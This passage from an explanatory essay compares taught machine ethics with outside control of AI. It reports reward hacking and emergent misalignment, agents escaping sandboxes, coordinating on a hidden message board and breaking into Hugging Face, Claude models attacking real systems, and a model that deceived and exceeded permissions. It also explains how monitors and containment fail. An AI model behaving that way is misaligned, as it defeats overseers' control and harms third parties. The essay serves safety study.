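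This average depends on the units. If the designer had written the utilitarian scores as −100, −200 and −500, the averages would be −52, −100.5 and −250, and the agent would push the man. Neither theory has changed, and there is no agreed rate for converting one theory's harms into the other's broken duties.

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore looked for methods that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever its units. In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory. The programs have equal voting budgets, and their votes are weighted by credence. They learn to vote tactically, so the agent takes the action favoured by the theory with slightly more credence and never diverts the trolley. In a simpler dilemma with only two options, the number of people in danger also did not affect the result. The number mattered somewhat more when the agent expected a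 second dilemma, because the programs then saved votes for whichever dilemma had more at stake.

Variance voting removes tactics by fixing the votes. It rescales each theory's scores to have the same spread and then chooses the action a with the highest total

Σ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where Cᵢ is the credence of theory i, Qᵢ(a) the score it gives to action a, μᵢ the average of its scores and σᵢ their standard deviation. Multiplying a theory's scores by 100 also multiplies σᵢ by 100, so units make no difference and the agent diverts the trolley.

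An option that the agent would never choose can change its decision. Suppose ten people are in danger, one person stands on the other track, and the utilitarian theory has 60% credence. If the agent applies the formula to this decision alone, it diverts the trolley. Suppose the agent could also press a button that causes a catastrophe, which the utilitarian theory scores at −300 and the duty-based theory at −10. The catastrophe raises the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores so much that the gap between one victim and ten shrinks to 0.06 standard deviations, while the duty-based gap between diverting and doing nothing is 0.22. The agent now does nothing, and the trolley hits the ten people.

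Nash voting did not have this problem, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that any method is free of flaws. They cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that a voting rule without random choices cannot both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one voter always decides. Their agents also operated in tiny grid worlds where the designers had entered every score by hand. A working robot would first have to recognise that it was facing a moral choice.

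### Few shared tests

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews several dozen papers published before January 2024. More than 20 of them changed the reward function, and many of the rest changed how the agent chose its actions. Hardly any research groups used the same test environments. In one environment, the agent plays Pac-Man but must not eat the ghosts. In another, it must put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at other agents. Researchers usually compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics, so the results do not show whether, for example, a constraint works better than ethics shaping.

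Vishwanath and colleagues also doubted that some of the tests were about ethics, since an agent that avoids forbidden squares on a grid is just following a restriction, and a robot chef can learn what its owner likes to eat without learning any ethics. They found that most of the papers did not specify whose values the agent was supposed to learn. They urge researchers to state their ethical assumptions, because anyone who builds on a method may adopt those assumptions without noticing.

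### Moral rewards for language models

A language model can already recognise many moral situations from ordinary text, which the agents in grid worlds could not. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) tried to change how such a model acts by giving it moral rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Typically, both earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator earns 4 and leaves the other with nothing. A player therefore earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does.

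One of their rewards is based on a duty and subtracts 3 points whenever the model defects against a player who has just cooperated. With the payoffs above, defecting then earns 1 or −2 instead of 4 or 1, so cooperating is better in both cases. Another reward is utilitarian and adds up both players' points, which makes mutual cooperation worth 6. Training on moral rewards could make a model abandon a selfish strategy learned earlier, and some of the moral strategies carried over to four other games. Tennant and colleagues contrast these explicit rewards with training on people's preferences between outputs, where the values stay implicit.

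The four other games were close relatives of the first, so this is limited evidence that the model had learned anything general. *Pedagogical Games* (2026) reports a harder test, in which a model trained on games that consisted only of numbers took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive settings unrelated to the games. The reduction occurred only after training on public goods games, in which players pay into a common pot that grows and is then shared equally. Two-player games of reciprocity, a family that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, had no such effect. The difficulty of the games also had to match the model's ability. Training on games may therefore teach good conduct, but the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most popular game for the purpose, looks like a poor choice.

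In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) used written dilemmas instead. They took 680 cases on which human annotators disagreed and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to decide each one in three ways, by utilitarian, duty-based and virtue-based reasoning. In one case, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but will soon be able to. Claude's utilitarian answer was to kill him, and its other two answers were to refuse. An and Du then selected 171 cases in which the three frameworks did not all agree. For each framework, they separately trained a small model on 119 of these cases and tested it on 50 others.

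For each case the model wrote four answers. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the framework's action, −1 for choosing the other action and −3 for an unclear decision. It also earned 0.3 points for each word from a list associated with the framework, up to 2 points, to encourage the right kind of reasoning. Training increased the probability of answers that scored above the group's average. An and Du argue that the word bonus is too small to reward a wrong decision expressed in fine language. But if all four answers choose the wrong action, their scores differ only by the word bonus, and training favours whichever answer uses the most listed words.

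The model's alignment score on the test cases rose from 0.207 to 0.964 after utilitarian training and to 0.657 after duty-based training. The duty-based score peaked halfway through training and then fell. Training on virtue ethics did not improve on the starting score of 0.586, possibly because the model already tended towards virtue ethics.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because they come from a formula that exaggerates differences between frameworks and are not percentages of correct answers. At one setting, a model that chose the utilitarian action in 70% of cases and each rival framework's action in 30% would score 0.79. An and Du also reported each model's best test score from any point in training, which favours scores that were high by chance. The test cases came from the same collection as the training cases, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would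 behave in a hospital or on a battlefield. Even a model that had learned the utilitarian labels perfectly would kill the wounded soldier, which the laws of war forbid.

### How laboratories train conduct

AI companies rarely write a moral reward by hand for a general-purpose model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which one they prefer. If the reward model gives the replies scores of r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

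1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so a lead of one point corresponds to 73%. The language model then trains to produce replies with high scores. To stop it from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. A number β sets the strength of this penalty.

This procedure can turn a small majority into a near-certainty. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a reply that comforts a dying patient with a lie, and 40% prefer an honest one. The reward model learns a difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the original model was equally likely to give either reply, the best policy lies with probability

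1 / (1 + e^(−0.41/β))

The model follows the majority view 60% of the time when β is 1, the same share as among the raters, and 98% of the time when β is 0.1. Developers choose this technical setting for other reasons, but it determines how often the model acts on the view held by the other 40% of raters.

Human comparisons are slow to collect and do not record the raters' reasons. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a method in which developers write a set of principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution, and a model judges which of two replies follows them better. These judgments replace human ones in training the reward model. Outsiders can read and criticise a published principle, which they cannot do with thousands of raters' choices. They still cannot tell how the judge interprets the principle in a particular case, and a judge built from a similar language model may make the same mistakes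 as the model it trains.

A third method trains a model to reason about rules before it answers. OpenAI described its version, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. The model first learns from examples in which the written reasoning refers to the relevant safety rules. Then, during reinforcement learning, another model that has the rules scores its answers. This should help with unfamiliar requests, because the model can check them against a rule instead of relying on similar requests from its training. However, the written reasoning may not accurately describe what produced the answer.

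In 2026 developers combine these methods with supervised fine-tuning and publish little about how much of each they use. IBM's account of its Granite 4.1 models is a partial exception. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude, which gives the reasons for its principles.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how models with training of this kind behave when good conduct can reduce their payoff. The study put nine models into repeated games set in moral scenarios. In one, the model runs one of two competing companies and can train its product on data that violates users' privacy. If both companies respect privacy, they share the new users equally. If only one violates it, that company gets 75% of them. If both violate it, watchdogs notice and the total falls to 60 users that month.

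None of the nine models consistently chose the moral action; their rates ranged from 7.9% to 76.3%. All of them behaved better when the game included the moral story. GPT-4o, for example, cooperated 68.1% of the time with the story and 20.1% without it, so the models did respond to the ethical stakes. But the best-behaved model, GPT-4o-mini, captured only about 24% of the available profit, while the worst-behaved captured about 92%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their results are weak evidence about today's systems. The profits matter more, because a company that trained its agents further on profit alone would reward the worst model's behaviour.

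### Reward hacking and its spread

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the developers' purpose in setting it. Examples include a model that flatters its raters and a programming agent that edits the tests its code has to pass.

Suppose a programming task pays 1 if all the tests pass. An honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, while editing the tests always works. Cheating then earns 1 on average and honesty 0.4, so training favours cheating as soon as the agent stumbles on it. If the developers detect 10% of cheating and replace the reward with a penalty P, cheating earns

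0.9 − 0.1P

and P has to exceed 5 before honesty pays better. That figure assumes the agent has only one way to cheat. If it finds another that the developers never detect, the penalty pushes it towards that one. An ethical reward is exposed to the same problem, because a model may find it easier to look considerate to the judge than to be considerate.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment in which its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks from the company's own reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and then misbehaved in ways that no reward had encouraged, including attempts at sabotage. Experiments on emergent misalignment found that training on bad code can also cause wider misbehaviour, but in those the researchers chose the bad examples, whereas this model produced its own while pursuing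 its reward. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts improved the model's behaviour in conversations, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent, which an auditor who only chatted with it could have missed.

Anthropic reported three remedies that worked. The first was to prevent the cheating, which requires developers to know about it. The second was to use a wider variety of situations in safety training. The third was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in the task. The model still learns to cheat, but its instructions now allow it, and the wider misconduct largely disappears. This fits the earlier finding that training on insecure code did no wider damage when the user had asked for such code.

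Other groups studied the same remedy, inoculation prompting, in 2025. A separate Anthropic study cites Tan and colleagues, who found that it can prevent emergent misalignment, and Azarbal and colleagues, who used it during reinforcement learning to reduce the cheating itself. The Anthropic study also reports that measuring how strongly a prompt brings out the unwanted behaviour does not reliably predict whether the prompt will work. In some cases the protection weakened when the model went through the training data more times, which is a concern for companies that train on a large scale.

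### Automated researchers

Developers can also train a fault away after it appears, and AI systems have begun to do some of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that repairs safety failures in language models with little human help. The agent reduced flattery, political bias and one kind of jailbreak.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader test, in which AI agents tried to correct ten known failures, among them deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once without making it less capable. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. Since an agent that optimises a benchmark might only be teaching the model to pass it, Chen and colleagues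 also used simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct and a benchmark that the agents had not worked on. The improvements held there too, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

According to Anthropic, whose model Claude did the automated research, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score on deception and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. If the original model deceived people in 40% of test cases, for example, it would do so in 6% after the automated researchers' changes and 32% after the human researchers' changes. Starting from experienced researchers' ideas did not improve the automated researchers' results.

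The paper says the fixes largely preserved the model's capabilities, whereas Anthropic's summary says they did not degrade them. A blog version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which is fairer. The agents could try one method after another because benchmarks already existed to score each attempt. No such benchmark exists for most of what a decent triage nurse does, so a hospital that wanted an agent to repair its triage model would first have to work out how to measure good triage.

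## Whether taught ethics can replace control from outside

Suppose the hospital does find a way to measure good triage, and its retrained model scores well. Nurses still check every decision the model makes, which costs money, so a manager proposes to stop the checks, arguing that the model has now learned how to behave. The hospital would need evidence that the training had worked, but it cannot get this by reading the model, because whatever the model learned about ethics is in the same unreadable parameters as everything else. It has to rely on the outside checks that the manager wants to stop, which means testing the model, watching it at work and comparing its decisions with the nurses' own.

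### Trust without inspection

The difficulty would disappear if someone could read a model's values directly. Researchers can find some concepts inside a network and trace some of its calculations, but they would need to test a method for detecting decent triage on cases where they already knew the answer.

The argument has a gap, because testing a system is different from supervising it. A driving examiner sits next to a learner for half an hour and then gets out of the car. The hospital could test its model for a year and then send the nurses back to the wards. So training cannot replace testing, but the two together might replace some supervision. How much depends on what the tests can prove. They can miss rare failures, a language model may detect that it is being tested, and conditions in the hospital may change afterwards. The hospital would have to keep checking at least a sample of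 decisions to know whether the test result still held.

Hospitals trust nurses without reading their brains. A nurse passes exams, works under supervision for a while, and then looks after patients alone at night. If that record is enough to trust her, an equally good one could be enough to trust a model.

This is a fair reply to anyone who demands to see inside a system before trusting it, but hospitals also keep some outside control over nurses. They lock up dangerous drugs, require a second signature for some doses and keep records, and nurses who harm patients can lose their licences. A model may also fail in ways that no nurse would.

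Another difference is that copying a model copies its faults. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each employ one triage nurse, and each nurse has a 1% chance of some serious hidden fault. About ten hospitals will have a faulty nurse, and colleagues may notice that she decides differently from other nurses. If all 1,000 hospitals instead use the same model, with the same 1% chance of a fault, the expected number of affected hospitals is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none is affected and a 1% chance that all are. If all are affected, none of them has a sound model to compare with the faulty one.

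### A trained conscience and a steered agent

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches directly in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*. They used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023. The benchmark has 134 text-based games, with more than 572,000 scenes in total. The player reads a description and picks an action from a list. Labels mark actions that involve wrongs such as killing, deception or theft, give the player power, or make other characters worse off. Mujtaba and colleagues chose ten games that covered these wrongs well and trained separate agents for each.

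The plain agent learned only to collect points. For each action a in a situation s it estimated a value Q(s, a), the total reward it could expect to follow. A second agent trained in the same way but with an "artificial conscience", a language model that scored each action for harm. If the score was above a threshold, training used a lower value:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ

where λ is the penalty. As with the hospital robot, this puts a price on harm without forbidding it.

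The third kind of agent had trained for points alone, like the first. While it played, a separate classifier estimated which of the available actions involved a particular wrong, and a program mixed the two:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

Here P_agent is the agent's own probability of choosing the action, P_classifier is higher for actions the classifier considers clean, and α sets how strong the steering is. In a made-up example, the agent would kill a guard with probability 80%, and the classifier gives that action 10%. Half steering (α = 0.5) reduces the probability to 45%, and full steering (α = 1) reduces it to 10%. A shield like the one on the water tank would have removed the action from the agent's options.

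The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and scales everything else so that random play scores 100:

| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Plain | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Trained conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Half steering | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Full steering | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |

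The trained conscience removed about nine-tenths of the plain agent's excess violations over random play and lowered its score by only 2 points, from 29.7. Half steering removed the whole excess but lost nearly half the points. Full steering had the fewest violations of the four trained or steered versions, but it earned no more than random play, because at α = 1 the agent's own skill no longer affects what it does. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method beats the trained conscience on ethical behaviour. It does produce fewer violations, but a hospital that also needs the work done would probably prefer the conscience.

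The steered figures are hard to interpret because each steered agent aimed to avoid a single wrong, while the points and total violations are averages over agents with different aims. The figures for killing and deception come from the agents that aimed to avoid that wrong, and full steering did much better than the conscience on both. Even an agent that used the benchmark's correct labels to avoid one wrong at a time still scored 82 for all violations. Agents steered away from killing also tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to murder in the games. Steering from outside therefore works best for a wrong that someone has named in advance.

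The comparison also leaves out written norms that anyone can read, such as those in the Glass-Box proposal. Both the steering classifiers and the conscience relied on learned models, and they differed in whether the model assessed actions during training or at the moment of choice. The steering classifiers are right about 89% of the time on average and miss about one in ten of the actions they should catch. Keeping the model outside the agent has a practical advantage, because an auditor can test it separately and a developer can replace it without retraining the agent.

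In another experiment, the researchers reversed the steering so that the classifiers favoured violations. This undid much of the trained conscience, and levels of killing, deception and intended harm rose close to those of the plain agent. Whoever controls the steering can therefore override what the agents learned in training. Steering away from violations reduced many of them further in agents that already had a conscience, which suggests that the two methods work better together. But these were small agents in games, and they had no way to tamper with the classifiers.

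### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got out of their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task.

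Training had made this reward hacking more likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that a model that drove the attack had trained on tasks where agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and that training had rewarded some of this. The agents also rarely gave up. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of these agents already had the answer through cheating, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scoring worked, but the attack would not have raised their scores.

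Containment failed too, because the agents found flaws in it that OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI had also left off protections that its customers' versions have, to measure what the models could do. It later found that its usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure in this test. People also missed warnings. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board, but those who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. They wiped the board while repairing the system, and within days the agents had built another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such signs.

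One agent called the attack "clearly unethical" and said it would not take part, and others argued against particular tactics. But another agent, which had recognised that it should not harm real systems, changed course when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to give it. An ethics exam that tests one model with one question at a time would probably miss this weakness.

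OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity in October, it got an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment. The result is encouraging, but the test favored the monitors because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from this same incident. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes that the investigation did not cover how effective the safeguards were, so it does not independently confirm OpenAI's claim.

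The investigation had other limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact what they published, though METR states that the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. They relied heavily on AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made one command look like another. These were small trials, and Greenblatt writes that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Still, a record is useful as an outside control only if the system cannot alter it.

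It is still unclear how much of the misconduct resulted from training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs produced it and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause.

### Three Claude models and a false belief

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The models had been through safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its public products. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open.

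The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and carried on.
- Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Its malicious software ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had broken in.

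Anthropic sees the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, but says Mythos 5 still fell short of how it should behave. It also cautions against drawing much from the newest model's better conduct, because three accidents are not a controlled experiment. The six runs amount to about one run in 23,500. That rate also depends on how often a run gave the models the chance to reach something real, so it does not measure their ethics.

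Whether this was a permitted exercise or a crime depended on whether the computers belonged to a real company, and most of the models were wrong about that much of the time. Ethical training can teach a model to stop when in doubt, but it can't supply that fact. Blocking the connection works whatever the model believes, but the people who relied on the block wrongly assumed it was in place and never checked.

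### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because training had not made it behave well enough. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed its permissions without checking back.

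Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI faced a choice between persistence and staying within limits. A simple reward scheme shows why the two conflict. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and b for stopping to ask for help. If b is 0, the agent gains nothing by stopping, so when a task is impossible it loses nothing by trying ever riskier methods. If b is 0.5, the agent does better to stop whenever its chance of honest success is below 50%, so it abandons a task that it had a 40% chance of completing.

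A developer could avoid this by rewarding stopping only on impossible tasks, but someone has to know which tasks those are. In the July tests, nobody had reliably sorted the impossible tasks from the very hard ones. OpenAI now plans to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification and stopping safely, and to train them to distrust instructions from other agents that lack authority. How well that works will depend on how well its graders recognise broken tasks.

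Another escape happened while OpenAI was tightening its controls. On 20 September a research model in training, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra, got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but Mint reports that the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. Under a rule OpenAI set in August for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this alert was one of those, the run was stopped about two hours late.

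According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家, OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The control would have saved most of the two and a half hours only if someone had given the instruction promptly.

### Safety cases

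In aviation and nuclear power, companies often have to combine such safeguards in a single argument, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For an AI agent, the argument might be that the agent rarely attempts anything forbidden, that its environment usually blocks the attempts, and that monitors catch most of the rest in time. Training has to support the first claim, containment the second and monitoring the third.

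If a is the chance that a run includes a forbidden attempt, c the chance that containment then fails, and m the chance that monitoring then fails as well, the chance of harm in one run is

a × c × m

With values of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the chance of harm is one in a million per run. But c must be the chance that containment fails under actual conditions. In July, agents that found a way out told the others. Once that happens, c is close to 1 for every agent that reads the message, and the chance of harm rises about a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. An agent that hides its reasoning could also raise a and m at once. A good safety case would have to show that one failure does not lead to another, which is harder than estimating each number separately.

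In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents of this kind before developers continue any reinforcement learning of their most advanced models. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

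By November, OpenAI had settled on a mix of outside controls and alignment, which means that a model acts as its developers intend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so during training it depends mostly on isolation and monitoring. After release, when the model has wider access, the company relies more on alignment but keeps controls on the surrounding system. Each stage requires a safety review. The company's own staff conduct these reviews under a committee of its foundation's board, so outsiders still have to trust OpenAI's judgement of its own evidence.

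A later proposal would at least give companies a common standard. According to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to show they have adequate safeguards before their models exceed agreed limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't specify what a model must do to pass.

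### How much to rely on each

The best reason to rely more on training is that nobody can list every harmful action or find every flaw in the controls around a model. The July agents escaped through flaws their developer did not know about, and more capable models will probably find more of them. A model that would not try to escape is safe even when someone forgets to secure the system it runs on. Isolation is also impractical for many ordinary uses, since an agent that handles someone's email needs a connection. For some judgements, such as which of two patients is more urgent, there may be no rule for an outside program to enforce.

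Outside limits are easier to verify than taught values. An engineer can quickly check whether an agent has permission to send email, and revoke it if so. Nobody can check a model's values in the same way, and training on something unrelated can change them, as in emergent misalignment. Outside limits also do not depend on what the model believes about its situation. Their record in 2026 is poor, but much of the failure came from controls that people had left off, never checked or been slow to use, and those faults are easier to correct than a model's character.

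Outside checks also show developers what to train. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and improve training, and added monitoring before it allowed limited use again. If it had stopped watching the model once it passed the earlier tests, it would not have had these failures to learn from.

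A sensible division is to set hard limits against outcomes that can be stated precisely and would be very harmful or irreversible, and to leave more of the other decisions to training. In the hospital, a simple program could alert a nurse whenever a patient with chest pain has waited ten minutes, whatever the model has decided. The model could still decide whether a patient with a sprained wrist is seen before one with a sprained ankle.

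The manager could also reduce the nurses' checking gradually. Suppose nurses check a random share s of the model's decisions and recognise every bad one they see. The average number of bad decisions up to and including the first that they catch is

1/s

If the nurses check every decision, they catch the first bad one. If they check one in ten, the first bad decision they catch will, on average, be the tenth. This number doesn't depend on how well the model has learned to behave. Better training makes bad decisions rarer, so ten of them might take 500 days instead of 50, but a fault can then stay hidden for longer. The hospital could accept seeing ten patients with sprains in the wrong order, but not ten heart attacks in the waiting room, so the nurses would have to keep checking every patient with chest pain.
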